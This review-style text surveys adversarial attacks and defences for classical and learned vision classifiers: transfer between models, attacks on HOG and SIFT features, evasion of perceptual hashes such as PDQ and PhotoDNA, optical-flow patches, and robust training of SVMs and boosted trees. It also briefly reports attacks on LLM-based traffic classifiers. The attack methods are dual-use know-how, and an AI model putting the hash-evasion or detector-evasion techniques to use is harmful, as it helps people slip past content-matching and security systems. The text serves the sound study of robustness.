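Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, studied transfer by measuring the distances between decision boundaries of different classifiers. They started from each MNIST test image, moved in a straight line, and recorded where logistic regression, an SVM and a neural network each changed the label. They used three directions for each image: towards the nearest image of another class, in the direction given by a gradient attack, and towards a random point that the classifier labels differently.

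In most cases, the classifiers' boundaries were closer to each other than to the starting image. In the direction of the nearest digit of another class, for example, logistic regression's boundary was about 4 from the image on average, and the other classifiers' boundaries were less than 1 from that boundary. An attack that goes slightly past the surrogate's boundary will therefore usually cross the target's too.

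Training a network on adversarial examples didn't move its decision boundary far enough to stop attacks made on another network from working on it. Along the attack direction, an ordinary network's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, and the gap between that boundary and a second ordinary network's was 0.32. Training the second network on adversarial examples widened the gap to 0.63, which is still small compared with the attack's length of 5.

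The boundaries were also close together in random directions, which suggests that the classifiers are similar in general and not just where attacks succeed. The gaps were much larger only in the attack direction computed from the SVM. Tramèr and colleagues think this is because their SVM handled the ten digits as ten separate problems, which changes how the attack works.

Another reason transfer doesn't require much precision is that many directions can work. If the loss is roughly linear and an attack needs only a fraction α of the increase in loss that the gradient direction gives, about 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions will achieve it, up to the number of pixels. If a fifth of the increase is enough, there are about 25. In experiments with changes of length 5, an average of 44 directions fooled one fully connected network, and 25 of them also fooled a second. For convolutional networks,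 an average of 15 directions fooled the surrogate, and only 2 of them transferred.

### An attack that needs no surrogate

Tramèr and colleagues also built an attack from the images alone. They subtracted the average image of a 7 from the average image of a 3 and shifted each digit along this difference, towards the other class, by an ℓ2 distance of 4. The digits stayed readable, though some showed a faint trace of the other digit. The table shows the attack's effect on four classifiers that distinguish 3s from 7s.

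| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Neural network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The attacker used no classifier, so the attack's success is direct evidence that part of the shared weakness comes from the data. The researchers prove that such a shift will fool a classifier on at least some images if its final weighted sum depends enough on the difference between the class averages and its internal features roughly preserve the direction of the shift. Only the convolutional network did not meet the second condition. It was also the hardest to fool, but it still got almost a quarter of the shifted digits wrong.

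The attack also worked on Android apps. Changing an average of fewer than 10 of 1,000 features reduced accuracy from more than 94% to 65% for a linear detector and from more than 94% to 72% for a neural network.

### When two vulnerable classifiers share nothing

An attack on one accurate but fragile classifier does not always transfer to another, because such classifiers can have different weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a case in which transfer fails. On ordinary images of 3s and 7s, attacks of length 4 transferred between a linear and a quadratic classifier more than 60% of the time. The researchers then changed two pixels, u and v, in the centre of each image, allowing them to be negative. The two pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7.

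The product uv is therefore negative for every 3 and positive for every 7. A quadratic classifier can multiply pixels, so it can tell the digits apart by this product alone. A linear classifier can only add u and v with fixed weights, and neither pixel on its own indicates the class, so it gives them no weight and still relies on the strokes.

Both classifiers were still easy to fool, but with different changes. Attacking the strokes fooled only the linear classifier, and reversing the sign of the product fooled only the quadratic one, so an attacker had to make both changes to fool both.

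The two classifiers were trained on the same images, so the data alone cannot determine which attacks transfer. Transfer also depends on which patterns each kind of classifier can use and which ones training favours. The example is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset behaves this way. The ridge classifier on Android apps comes fairly close, though there the classifiers differed in how they were trained, not in which patterns they could use.

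### Which explanations fit

Of the proposed explanations, the evidence least supports the idea that each design has its own weakness. On images of 8s and 9s, attacks made on a strongly regularised network raised a linear SVM's error from 2% to 63%, only 16 percentage points below the error from a direct attack. This result also counts against defending the superposition explanation by saying that networks and linear classifiers fail for separate reasons.

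Gradient alignment predicts transfer well among classifiers with smooth scores, as it should if the linear explanation is right. But it doesn't explain why the gradients are aligned. For digits, much of the reason is that several kinds of classifier depend on the same broad difference between the classes, as the attack built from class averages shows. This supports a weaker form of the view that transfer comes from the data, one in which classifiers can rely on different patterns when more than one would separate the classes.

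Missing data best explains the poor transfer from the weakly regularised linear SVM, because that SVM's weights depend heavily on which images were in the training set. But missing data doesn't explain why a linear SVM and a network trained on separate images have such similar gradients.

Attacks also transfer between kinds of classifier in newer work on a very different task. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tested adversarial examples against large language models that detect attacks on computer networks. Examples computed on logistic regression succeeded 50.5% of the time on average, and those computed on boosted trees succeeded 50.1% of the time. The kind of classifier used to compute them made little difference, but the paper states that this does not establish why the attacks transfer.

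For images, the evidence for transfer is strongest on handwritten digits, where even the difference between two class averages helps predict the label. Objects in photographs vary much more in position and background, so their averages are less informative and classifiers may have more freedom to rely on different patterns. Attacks on photographs still transfer between very different systems. Hsain and colleagues found that attacks computed on a neural network lowered the accuracy of classifiers that receive only HOG features.

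## Do hand-designed image features keep attacks out?

Hand-designed features such as HOG and SIFT discard most of an image before classification, so an attack can work only through what is left. These features might offer protection if classifiers are vulnerable because of patterns they learn from raw pixels. But many of the features are sums of small local measurements, so faint changes could still add up.

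### How HOG turns pixels into counts

*Generating Adversarial Examples with an Optimized Quality* (2020) gives the main steps of HOG as gradient computation, orientation binning and block normalisation. "Gradient" here means the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels, which is different from the input gradient that an attacker follows. A typical version works like this:

1. Convert the picture to grey, for instance as 0.30 × red + 0.59 × green + 0.11 × blue.
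2. At each pixel, subtract the left neighbour's brightness from the right neighbour's to get gₓ, and the upper neighbour's from the lower neighbour's to get g_y. The strength of the edge is √(gₓ² + g_y²), and its direction is the angle whose tangent is g_y/gₓ.
3. Divide the picture into square cells. In each cell, sort the pixels into a few bins by edge direction and add up the strengths in each bin.
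4. Group neighbouring cells into overlapping blocks. Join all the counts in a block into one list v and divide it by its length, √(‖v‖₂² + c), where c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
5. Join the lists from all the blocks.

A 64 × 64 picture with 8-pixel cells and six bins has 8 × 8 × 6 = 384 counts. Blocks of 2 × 2 cells fit in 7 × 7 positions and hold 24 counts each, so the final list has 1,176 numbers. The longer list repeats the same 384 counts, with most cells appearing four times, scaled by different neighbours each time.

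These steps filter out several kinds of change. Brightening every pixel equally doesn't change the differences in step 2. Doubling the contrast doubles every count, and step 4 undoes that. Moving an edge by a pixel within its cell barely affects the counts. Much of a colour change also disappears. For example, raising a pixel's red value by 2 levels and lowering its green value by 1 changes the grey value by only 0.01.

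Faint patterns in blank areas can still add up to as large a count as a real edge, but how much this matters depends on the blocks. Suppose a cell of plain sky has a count of 0.2 in each of its six bins, and an attacker with ε = 4/255 adds faint stripes that raise one bin's count by 2. The table shows that bin's value after normalisation.

| Cells in the block | Before the attack | After the attack |
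|---|---|---|
| The sky cell alone | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| The sky cell and a neighbour with an edge count of 8 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

When the sky cell is normalised alone, dividing by its small length magnifies the stripes until the cell looks like a sharp edge. If the block also contains a real edge, the stripes stay small after normalisation. Larger blocks are more likely to contain such an edge, so they should weaken this kind of attack, except in the middle of a wide blank area.

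### Attacks from a network on HOG classifiers

Hsain and colleagues tested whether attacks made without any knowledge of HOG would still fool classifiers that use HOG features. They computed FGSM and PGD images on a surrogate, a VGG16 convolutional network that they had fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They then extracted HOG features from the images and gave them to four classical classifiers and a small neural network trained on unaltered pictures. They tried seven HOG settings with ε = 4/255 and repeated one with ε = 8/255.

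At the smaller budget, FGSM reduced the classical classifiers' accuracy by 16.6% to 59.1% of its original value. Hsain and colleagues conclude that this strongly refutes the idea that HOG protects a classifier. But they seem to have measured the original accuracy on the training images. The table therefore also gives the accuracy from cross-validation, which tests each classifier on images left out of its training. The table covers the basic setting, in which each cell is normalised on its own.

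| Classifier | Unaltered, cross-validation | Unaltered, apparently training images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, k = 3 | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% |
| RBF SVM | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% |

The RBF SVM lost 58% of its accuracy under FGSM, but its accuracy was still only slightly lower than on new, unaltered pictures. Much of the loss may have occurred because the altered pictures no longer matched the ones the SVM had memorised. Nearest neighbours did better under attack than on new, unaltered pictures, probably because many altered pictures were still close to their stored originals. The linear SVM lost 35% of its accuracy, and this result is the most reliable of the four because the linear SVM had memorised almost nothing.

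Larger blocks helped three of the four classifiers. This table gives the share of accuracy lost to FGSM at ε = 4/255.

| Classifier | Single cells | 2 × 2 blocks | 3 × 3 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, k = 3 | 44% | 28% | 17% |
| Decision tree | 41% | 44% | 51% |
| Linear SVM | 35% | 31% | 27% |
| RBF SVM | 58% | 44% | 31% |

Hsain and colleagues suggest that normalising over a larger area smooths out the attack. This explanation fits the sky example and the linear SVM's modest improvement. The larger improvements for nearest neighbours and the RBF SVM are harder to interpret, because the longer feature lists may also make it easier to match an altered picture to its stored original. The paper reports a loss of 17–31% with the best setting, but this range leaves out the decision tree, which lost 51%.

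FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 32 combinations of classical classifier and configuration, although PGD was the stronger attack on VGG16. This reversal is not specific to HOG, because it also occurred with AlexNet, a convolutional network that takes pixels as input. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 90% to 77% under FGSM and to 83% under PGD. Hsain and colleagues suspect that PGD exploits details of VGG16 that HOG discards, but that would not explain the AlexNet result. Part of the reason may be that FGSM distorts the image more, since it changes nearly every pixel by the full ε while PGD can change many pixels by less.

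AlexNet lost 14% of its accuracy, about half as much as the linear SVM lost with the best HOG setting. HOG therefore showed no advantage over raw pixels in this experiment. It had no control with random noise of the same size, so some of the loss may come from general damage to the edges. It also used only one surrogate and had no repeated runs. The small neural network scored 48.5% in one configuration and 42.0% in another with identical unaltered features, so differences of several points may be due to chance.

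The size of the changes is also uncertain. Hsain and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between the original and altered pictures at ε = 8/255. For a picture of ordinary brightness, a change that small should leave the similarity at about 0.998. Either they computed the similarity from something other than the raw pixel values, or the changes were larger than stated.

### Telling an attack from noise

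An experiment on image search includes the missing control. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2019), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Queries?*, used about 5,000 photographs from Oxford, in which a search engine had to find other pictures of the building in a query photograph. The score is 100 if every picture of that building ranks above all the others. To attack the search, they altered the query x by an amount v that moved a neural network's features f as far as possible:

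maximise ‖f(x) − f(x + v)‖², subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε

They then searched with the altered queries, using the network's features and three kinds of hand-designed features. Two of the hand-designed kinds were CEDD, which counts colours and edge textures over the whole picture, and GIST, which records how much coarse and fine detail each region contains. They also tested the network's features, CEDD and GIST with random noise that degraded the picture about as much as the attack did.

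| Features | Original query | Attack made on the network | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 74.4 | 2.3 | 71.5 |
| SIFT | 51.6 | 44.1 | – |
| CEDD | 10.8 | 2.5 | 10.7 |
| GIST | 19.3 | 14.7 | 14.7 |

Noise lowered the GIST score exactly as much as the attack did, so the attack appears to have exploited nothing specific to GIST. On a similar collection from Paris, noise lowered the score more than the attack did. With CEDD, the attack removed three-quarters of the score and noise removed almost none. Liu and colleagues suggest that the attack's structured patterns disturb texture measurements more than random specks do. CEDD found few of the right pictures even before the attack, and the gap between attack and noise was narrower on the Paris collection, where the score fell from 9.6 to 5.1 under attack and to 8.3 with noise. The CEDD results are still good evidence that a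 pattern designed to mislead a network can also mislead a hand-designed feature.

SIFT lost only 15% of its score, and some of that loss may come from general damage to the images. When Liu and colleagues instead computed the attack on a network of a different design, the original network's score fell to 2.9, although these queries were more visibly degraded. The attack therefore transferred almost completely between the two networks but only weakly to SIFT. All of the changes to the queries were fairly large. The altered queries in the table averaged 0.69 on a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures.

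### Attacks designed for SIFT

An attacker who knows that a system uses SIFT can target its steps. SIFT first blurs the picture by two slightly different amounts and subtracts one result from the other. It does this at several scales and places a keypoint wherever the difference is higher or lower than at all neighbouring positions and scales. It then finds the main edge direction around each keypoint, measures the other edge directions relative to it, and counts them in a 4 × 4 grid with eight bins per square, which makes 128 numbers. Amerini, Barni and colleagues (2012) explain in a tutorial on removing keypoints that SIFT weights each pixel by the strength of its edge, much as HOG does.

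In 2009, Hsu and colleagues proposed hiding a picture from SIFT by erasing its keypoints, which SIFT finds by looking for peaks in values computed from the image. For each keypoint, the attacker adds a small patch that makes the peak equal to the second-highest value nearby, so there is no longer a single peak. *Understanding the Security and Robustness of SIFT* (Do, Kijak and colleagues, 2010) tested this attack on a search engine holding 100,000 pictures from Flickr. The researchers attacked 1,000 of the pictures at seven strengths, and the engine found the original every time.

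The attack failed because erasing a keypoint usually creates another one close by. The pictures had 1,034 keypoints on average. The strongest attack erased 871 and accidentally created 605 new ones, typically about three times the keypoint's scale away. The areas around the old and new keypoints overlap heavily, so the 128 numbers change little and still match. Do and colleagues note that Hsu's group had not counted the new keypoints.

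The same researchers soon found attacks that did work on a collection of that size. *Deluding Image Recognition in SIFT-based CBIR Systems* reports that an attacker can conceal pictures by erasing keypoints and forging new ones at the same time. *Enlarging hacker's toolbox* (2012) describes small patches that change the main direction at a keypoint. If that direction turns by 45 degrees, every edge count moves into the next of the eight bins and the grid turns as well, so the numbers no longer match even though the edges have hardly changed. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020) calls this dependence on direction the Achilles' heel of SIFT.

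SIFT filters out small changes to an image as long as they don't alter which keypoints it detects or the main directions it assigns to them. If a keypoint's main direction changes, the 128 numbers that describe the keypoint can change abruptly. But an image search engine compares hundreds of keypoints per picture, so an attacker has to disrupt a large share of them.

This redundancy may explain why attacks of the same type had less effect in the Oxford experiment, where the engine had to match different photographs of a building rather than copies of one photograph. Liu and colleagues tried five methods to remove or add keypoints. Only two clearly lowered the score. The better one lowered it from 51.6 to 42.2, about as much as the attack designed for a network, but degraded the pictures much less. *SIFT-Graph* (2025) proposes to defend neural networks with SIFT keypoints, because under small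 changes the keypoints may shift slightly but tend to remain on the same corners and edges. This is consistent with the failure of the 2009 attack, but we can infer little from it about attackers who forge keypoints deliberately.

### Attacks designed for edge and texture counts

*Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification* (Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira, 2019) reports that Ramanathan and colleagues used simulated annealing to directly attack a linear SVM on HOG features. The attack makes a small random change to the picture, recomputes the SVM's score, and keeps the change if the score has moved towards the decision boundary. To avoid getting stuck, it also keeps some changes that move the score away, but less often as the search goes on. It fooled the classifier with noise that people could not see, so HOG's coarse bins do not block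 every small change.

Hafemann and colleagues consider searches of this kind because, they say, HOG is non-differentiable. HOG is easier to attack than that description suggests. A pixel's vote is the strength of its edge, which varies smoothly with the neighbouring pixels except where it is zero. The only jumps occur when the edge's direction crosses into another bin. An attacker could therefore use derivatives for most of the computation.

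Hafemann and colleagues' own experiments used handwritten signatures and a different feature, the local binary pattern. Computing it involves comparing each pixel with its eight neighbours, noting which are at least as bright, and counting how often each pattern occurs. Their version yields 200 numbers per signature. For each person, they trained one SVM on these counts and another on features from a convolutional network, then attacked both with simulated annealing. The table shows how often the attack got a genuine signature rejected, the average size of the successful changes (root mean square, with 255 grey levels), and how often it got a skilled forgery accepted.

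| Features and SVM | Genuine signatures rejected | Change needed to get a rejection | Forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture counts, linear | 63% | 0.40 | 39% |
| Texture counts, RBF | 100% | 0.36 | 0% |
| Network, linear | 99% | 5.69 | 2% |
| Network, RBF | 99% | 5.17 | 2% |

When simulated annealing got a signature rejected, it needed about a fourteenth as much change against texture counts as against the network. Simulated annealing is a poor way to attack a network, but even a strong gradient attack on the network needed changes of 1.35 and 1.40, over three times as much as was needed against texture counts.

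The likely reason is that the researchers had set the blank background of every signature to exactly zero. Neighbouring pixels there are equally bright, so the slightest trace of grey changes the pattern. In an extreme case, the boundary attack made the RBF SVM reject every genuine signature with an average change of 10⁻⁹ grey levels. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file would erase a change that small, and Hafemann and colleagues did not round their altered images to whole grey levels, so the real danger is smaller than these figures suggest. But a feature that records only which of two pixels is brighter can turn a tiny change into a large one, as can a decision tree with a threshold near zero.

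The RBF SVM on texture counts never accepted a forgery, in this attack or the boundary attack. Far from the training examples, its score settles at a constant. That constant probably meant rejection, because each person's SVM had trained on five of their genuine signatures and five from every other person. This would also explain why it was so easy to get genuine signatures rejected, since any unusual set of counts would be refused. For a bank, refusing a genuine signature may cost less than accepting a forgery.

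The texture counts were safer but less accurate on unaltered signatures. At the threshold where the SVMs wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected signatures equally often, the texture counts gave error rates of 20% to 28%, against 5% to 12% for the network. The zero success rate may also reflect weak attacks. Against the network's linear SVM, a gradient attack got 99% of skilled forgeries accepted, while simulated annealing got only 2% accepted. Hafemann and colleagues had no gradient attack for the texture counts.

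### Perceptual hashes

Perceptual hashes discard even more information than HOG does. They reduce a picture to a short code so that a platform can recognise copies of known images after resizing or recompression. Meta's PDQ keeps 256 bits that describe a small grey version of the picture (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*). The hashes pHash and ISCC also describe a coarse pattern of light and dark.

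Designers built perceptual hashes to handle ordinary image processing, not deliberate attacks. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite black-box attacks that let images evade detection by PDQ and by PhotoDNA, another widely used hash, and that gave an image the same hash as a different image chosen by the attacker. Keeping only the coarse layout of an image therefore doesn't guarantee protection.

Studies disagree about black-box attacks, in which the attacker has no inside knowledge of the system. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) found that an attacker could alter over 99.9% of images to escape a match while keeping their content. A looser matching threshold would make this harder, but the paper estimates that a threshold loose enough to matter would probably flag more than a billion innocent images a day. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and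 Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) found PDQ, PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash notably robust to black-box attacks. It attributes this partly to random variation in how the hashes are generated, and proposes adding more. The two papers may differ in how much visible change they allow, since a picture can keep its content and still look noticeably altered.

### Systems that held up better

Some systems with hand-designed features have done better than neural networks under attack. Hsain and colleagues cite a cat-and-dog classifier by Siddique, Browne and Grimshaw that combined HOG and SIFT features. It scored 81.06% on images strongly altered by FGSM, compared with 70.38% for a VGG network. *Lateralized Learning for Multi-Class Visual Classification Tasks* (Siddique, Browne and Grimshaw, 2023) extended the approach to 200 kinds of bird. One half of the system recognises parts, such as a beak or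 a wing, and the other recognises the whole bird, so an attacker has to mislead both.

Siddique and colleagues report that the newer system beat deep networks by 19.05% to 41.02% on normal images and by 1.36% to 49.22% on adversarial ones. If both ranges cover the same networks, at least one network nearly matched the HOG-and-SIFT system on adversarial images, so it lost a smaller share of its accuracy than that system did. The comparison also depends on which model the attacks were made for, because FGSM images computed on a network attack that network directly but affect another system only if they transfer, which favours the other system. The division into parts and wholes may also account for some of the advantage, so these results don't isolate what HOG and SIFT contribute.

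The clearest difference between classical and learned methods comes from optical flow, the task of estimating how each pixel moves between two video frames. Classical methods look for the motion (u, v) that makes the frames agree, by minimising a penalty on

I(x, y, t) − I(x + u, y + v, t + 1)

where I is the brightness, together with a penalty on motion that varies too abruptly. Networks learn to predict the motion directly.

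In *Attacking Optical Flow*, Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019) pasted a small patch into both frames and chose its pattern to reverse the direction of the estimated motion. In the test below, they designed one patch against FlowNet2 and PWC-Net together and tried it on seven methods. The error is the average distance in pixels between the estimated and true motion.

| Method | Type | Error without patch | Error with patch |
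|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | Network | 14.56 | 86.12 |
| FlowNet2 | Network | 11.90 | 36.13 |
| PWC-Net | Network with image pyramid | 11.03 | 11.01 |
| SpyNet | Network with image pyramid | 20.26 | 20.39 |
| Back2Future | Network with image pyramid | 17.49 | 17.44 |
| EpicFlow | Classical | 4.52 | 4.66 |
| LDOF | Classical | 9.20 | 9.17 |

The patch barely affected the classical methods. A patch that stays in the same place in both frames matches itself exactly at zero motion, which is the correct estimate, so its pattern does little to favor a wrong estimate in a method that checks whether the frames match. FlowNetC does not check its final estimate this way, and the patch corrupted its estimates far from the patch itself.

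But three of the five networks resisted just as well. These networks use an image pyramid: they first estimate the motion on a small version of the frames and then refine it, an idea that SpyNet took from classical methods. Even when Ranjan and colleagues designed a patch for one of these networks alone, that network's error rose by at most 13%, compared with up to 555% for FlowNetC. They never designed a patch against a classical method, so the classical methods were tested less severely than the networks.

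*Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021) narrows the weakness further, describing FlowNetC as the only truly vulnerable flow network. Its close relative FlowNetS, which has neither an image pyramid nor FlowNetC's layer for comparing the two frames, is quite robust. *Detection Defenses* (2023) also found that patches hardly affected most flow networks, with FlowNetC again the exception. The more accurate networks correctly estimated zero motion for the patch. In optical flow, resistance to patches therefore depends on each method's design, and both learned and classical methods can have it.

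## Which classifiers resist best when each is attacked and trained properly?

The classical optical-flow methods looked robust partly because nobody had designed a patch for them. Many comparisons between kinds of classifier have the same flaw. A fair comparison needs four things:

1. the same images for every classifier, and the same norm for every change
2. the strongest known attack on each kind of classifier
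3. similar clean accuracy
4. a control with random noise of the same size

The condition on clean accuracy is the hardest to meet, and ignoring it can reverse a ranking. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) trained boosted trees to resist attacks on CIFAR-10. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues) did the same with a vision transformer. Both let the attacker change every colour value by up to 8/255.

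| Classifier | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 41.5% | 25.3% | 16.2 | 39% |
| Vision transformer | 95.8% | 75.0% | 20.8 | 22% |

The trees lost fewer percentage points of accuracy, but the transformer lost a smaller share of its original accuracy. Both measures can mislead, because a classifier that gives every image the same label loses nothing on either. Accuracy under attack is a better guide, and the transformer's was three times as high as the trees'.

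### An attack made for the wrong classifier

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) shows how much the choice of attack matters. It compared nearest neighbours on MNIST with a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. At ε = 0.5, changes that reduced the network's accuracy to 0% left nearest neighbours with 78% accuracy.

That 78% cannot be a true measure of robustness. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every pixel of any digit the same mid-grey. Whatever label the classifier gives this blank image is wrong for every digit from the other nine classes, so no classifier can keep more than about 11% accuracy against the best possible attack. An attack that the researchers designed for nearest neighbours fooled that classifier but failed on the network.

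Wang and colleagues explain why attacks made on neural networks often fail on nearest-neighbour classifiers. When the task is to tell 1s from 7s, such attacks brighten many pixels that are dark in both digits. This moves the image away from the stored images of both, so the nearest stored image may well stay the same.

### Six classifiers and three norms

Schott, Rauber and colleagues came closer to a fair test in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018). They ran many attacks on each of six classifiers and kept the smallest successful change for each digit. The table gives the medians of these changes, counting the change as zero if the classifier got the digit wrong without an attack. These results are now mainly of historical interest, and newer attacks might lower some of them.

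| Classifier | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 99.1% | 1.1 | 0.08 | 9 |
| The same, with pixels rounded to black or white | 98.5% | 0.9 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 | 0.19 | 10 |
| Network trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 98.8% | 1.4 | 0.34 | 4 |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 2.3 | 0.23 | 22 |
| The same, with rounded pixels | 99.0% | 1.3 | 0.44 | 36 |

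The fourth classifier is the network from Mądry and colleagues. It was much harder to fool than nearest neighbours in ℓ∞ and about equally hard in ℓ2. When the attacker changed as few pixels as possible, it was much easier to fool than nearest neighbours, and easier even than the ordinary network. Its training had protected it against faint changes to every pixel, but strong changes to four pixels could still fool it.

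Rounding the pixels gave an ordinary network the same ℓ∞ median of 0.34. Most MNIST pixels are already black or white, so rounding removes any change to them smaller than 0.5. High ℓ∞ robustness on MNIST may therefore be weak evidence of how well a classifier recognises digits.

Schott and colleagues proposed analysis by synthesis, which trains one image generator per digit, finds the image from each generator that best matches the input, and picks the digit with the best match. The method is much like a nearest-neighbour rule that uses generated images instead of stored ones. It did best against ℓ2 attacks, but an early version for CIFAR-10 was only 54% accurate on unaltered pictures.

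The budget can also reverse a ranking. At ε = 0.3, the network trained against attacks kept 88% accuracy and the rounded version of analysis by synthesis kept 77%, although the rounded version had the higher median. The network had been trained at exactly that budget, and Schott and colleagues note that a budget of 0.35 would have strongly favoured their own classifier.

As a control, the experiment also tested random noise with an ℓ2 length of 1.5, which left all six classifiers with 89% to 98% accuracy, while attacks of that length left them with 3% to 80%. The attack results are less reliable because the attacks on nearest neighbours were not exact. Even attacks on networks had been misleading before. Mądry and colleagues had reported a median ℓ2 distance above 5 for their network, but the boundary attack found a median of only 1.4.

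### Support vector machines already train against an attacker

Only one of those six classifiers had been trained on attacked images. Ordinary SVM training already includes a defence of this kind. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008) that the usual penalty on large weights is equivalent to training against an attacker who can move the training images.

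Suppose the attacker can shift each training image xᵢ by δᵢ, as long as the lengths of all the shifts add up to at most c. The SVM's loss on an image with label yᵢ is max[1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b), 0]. If no flat boundary separates the training classes perfectly, then choosing w and b to minimise the worst total loss the attacker can cause is the same as minimising

c‖w‖ + Σ max[1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b), 0]

This is because a shift of length c changes a linear score by at most c‖w‖, and the attacker can achieve the full change by using the whole budget on one misclassified image. For example, if ‖w‖ is 2 and c is 0.5, the loss on that image rises by 1. The theorem needs imperfect separation because a well-classified image can have zero loss both before and after the shift, so some of the budget used on it would not raise the loss.

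The standard SVM penalises ½‖w‖² rather than ‖w‖, but this only changes the value of C that gives the same classifier. The attacker's norm matters more because it determines how w is measured in the penalty. The penalty is the ordinary length of w for an ℓ2 budget and ‖w‖₁ for an ℓ∞ budget, the same sum of absolute weights that measures how far many small changes can move a linear score.

This protection is weaker than it sounds, because all the training images share one budget. With c = 5 and 10,000 images, the attacker could move one image by 5 or every image by 0.0005. A real evasion attack can spend its full ε on each image. Training against that attacker would mean minimising

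Σ max[1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ε‖w‖, 0]

Here the penalty is inside every term, so each image needs a wider margin. Xu and colleagues consider such a defence too conservative for ordinary noise, which is unlikely to push every image in the worst direction at once. But an evasion attacker does push every image in the worst direction.

For an RBF SVM, the guarantee applies to shifts in the kernel's feature space, not to shifts of the pixels. The training images are always separable in that space, so the penalty gives only an upper limit on the damage.

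Strong regularisation seems to have a real but modest practical benefit, since direct attacks still fooled Demontis and colleagues' strongly regularised linear SVM on most 8s and 9s. The distance between the class averages also limits how robust any accurate linear SVM can become.

### Trees with safer thresholds

Trees gain far more from training. An ordinary tree picks the test that best separates the training images, even if many of them lie close to the threshold. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with ten points. One test labels 80% of them correctly, but none once an attacker can move each point slightly. Another labels 70% correctly with or without the attack.

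Robust splitting scores each possible test by its worst case. If an image's pixel value lies within ε of the test's threshold, the attacker can send the image to either side. With 100 such images there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check. For boosted trees, the method therefore checks only four cases: the attacker moves none of these images, moves all to the left, moves all to the right, or moves each to the opposite side. It keeps the worst score.

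On MNIST, robust splitting raised the average ℓ∞ change an approximate attack needed to fool boosted trees from 0.072 to 0.373, and accuracy stayed at 98.0%. For 2s and 6s, where an exact attack was feasible, the average rose from 0.064 to 0.315.

Kantchelian and colleagues found that adding attacked images during training made boosted trees easier to fool in most norms. Chen and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that boosting never revises its early trees, so trees built before the attacked images were added stay in the final model. Robust splitting protects every tree, including the first.

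Andriushchenko and Hein instead train boosted trees to improve a guarantee. For a score that sums the trees fₜ, with label y equal to +1 or −1, they use the fact that

min y Σ fₜ(x + δ) ≥ Σ min y fₜ(x + δ)

where each minimum covers all changes δ within the budget. The left side is the worst that a real attacker can do with one change to the image. The right side allows a different change for each tree, which is easy to compute by checking the leaves that the image can reach. If the right side is positive, no attack within the budget can change the label.

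The guarantee can be too pessimistic. Suppose raising a pixel lowers one tree's contribution by 1, and lowering the same pixel lowers another tree's by 1. The right side counts both losses, though a real attacker can cause only one. In practice the difference was small. For 2s and 6s, the guarantee capped the error under attack at 4.1%, and an exact attack produced an error of 3.8%.

The next table compares four ways of training boosted trees. Each cell gives the error on unaltered images, then the error under an exact ℓ∞ attack.

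| Images and budget | Ordinary | With attacked images added | Robust splitting | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 6, 0.3 | 0.4%, 89.6% | 2.3%, 15.1% | 0.5%, 6.9% | 0.7%, 3.8% |
| Sandals and sneakers, 0.1 | 1.7%, 99.8% | 5.5%, 14.1% | 3.1%, 13.2% | 3.6%, 8.0% |
| Speed limits 30 and 70, 8/255 | 14.2%, 31.4% | 16.2%, 26.7% | 11.5%, 28.8% | 13.8%, 20.9% |

The improvement on digits is large, but MNIST makes it easy because more than 80% of its pixels are exactly 0 or 1. After training with the guarantee, nearly all the trees' thresholds lay between 0.3 and 0.7, where a change of 0.3 cannot push a black or white pixel across. These trees therefore work much like rounding the pixels, whereas the ordinary trees had many thresholds close to 0 or 1.

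Colour values in photographs have no such gap. If they were spread evenly, a budget of 8/255 would let an attacker reverse any one test for about 6% of images, so about six out of 100 separate tests would be open to attack on a typical image. This helps explain why the trees with a guarantee still got 74.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures wrong under attack. On all ten MNIST digits, at ε = 0.3, their error rate under attack was 12.5%, close to the 11.2% that the best attack known in 2018 achieved against the network from Mądry and colleagues.

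### Adversarial training of networks

The usual defence for networks, adversarial training, chooses the weights θ to minimise the average of

max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

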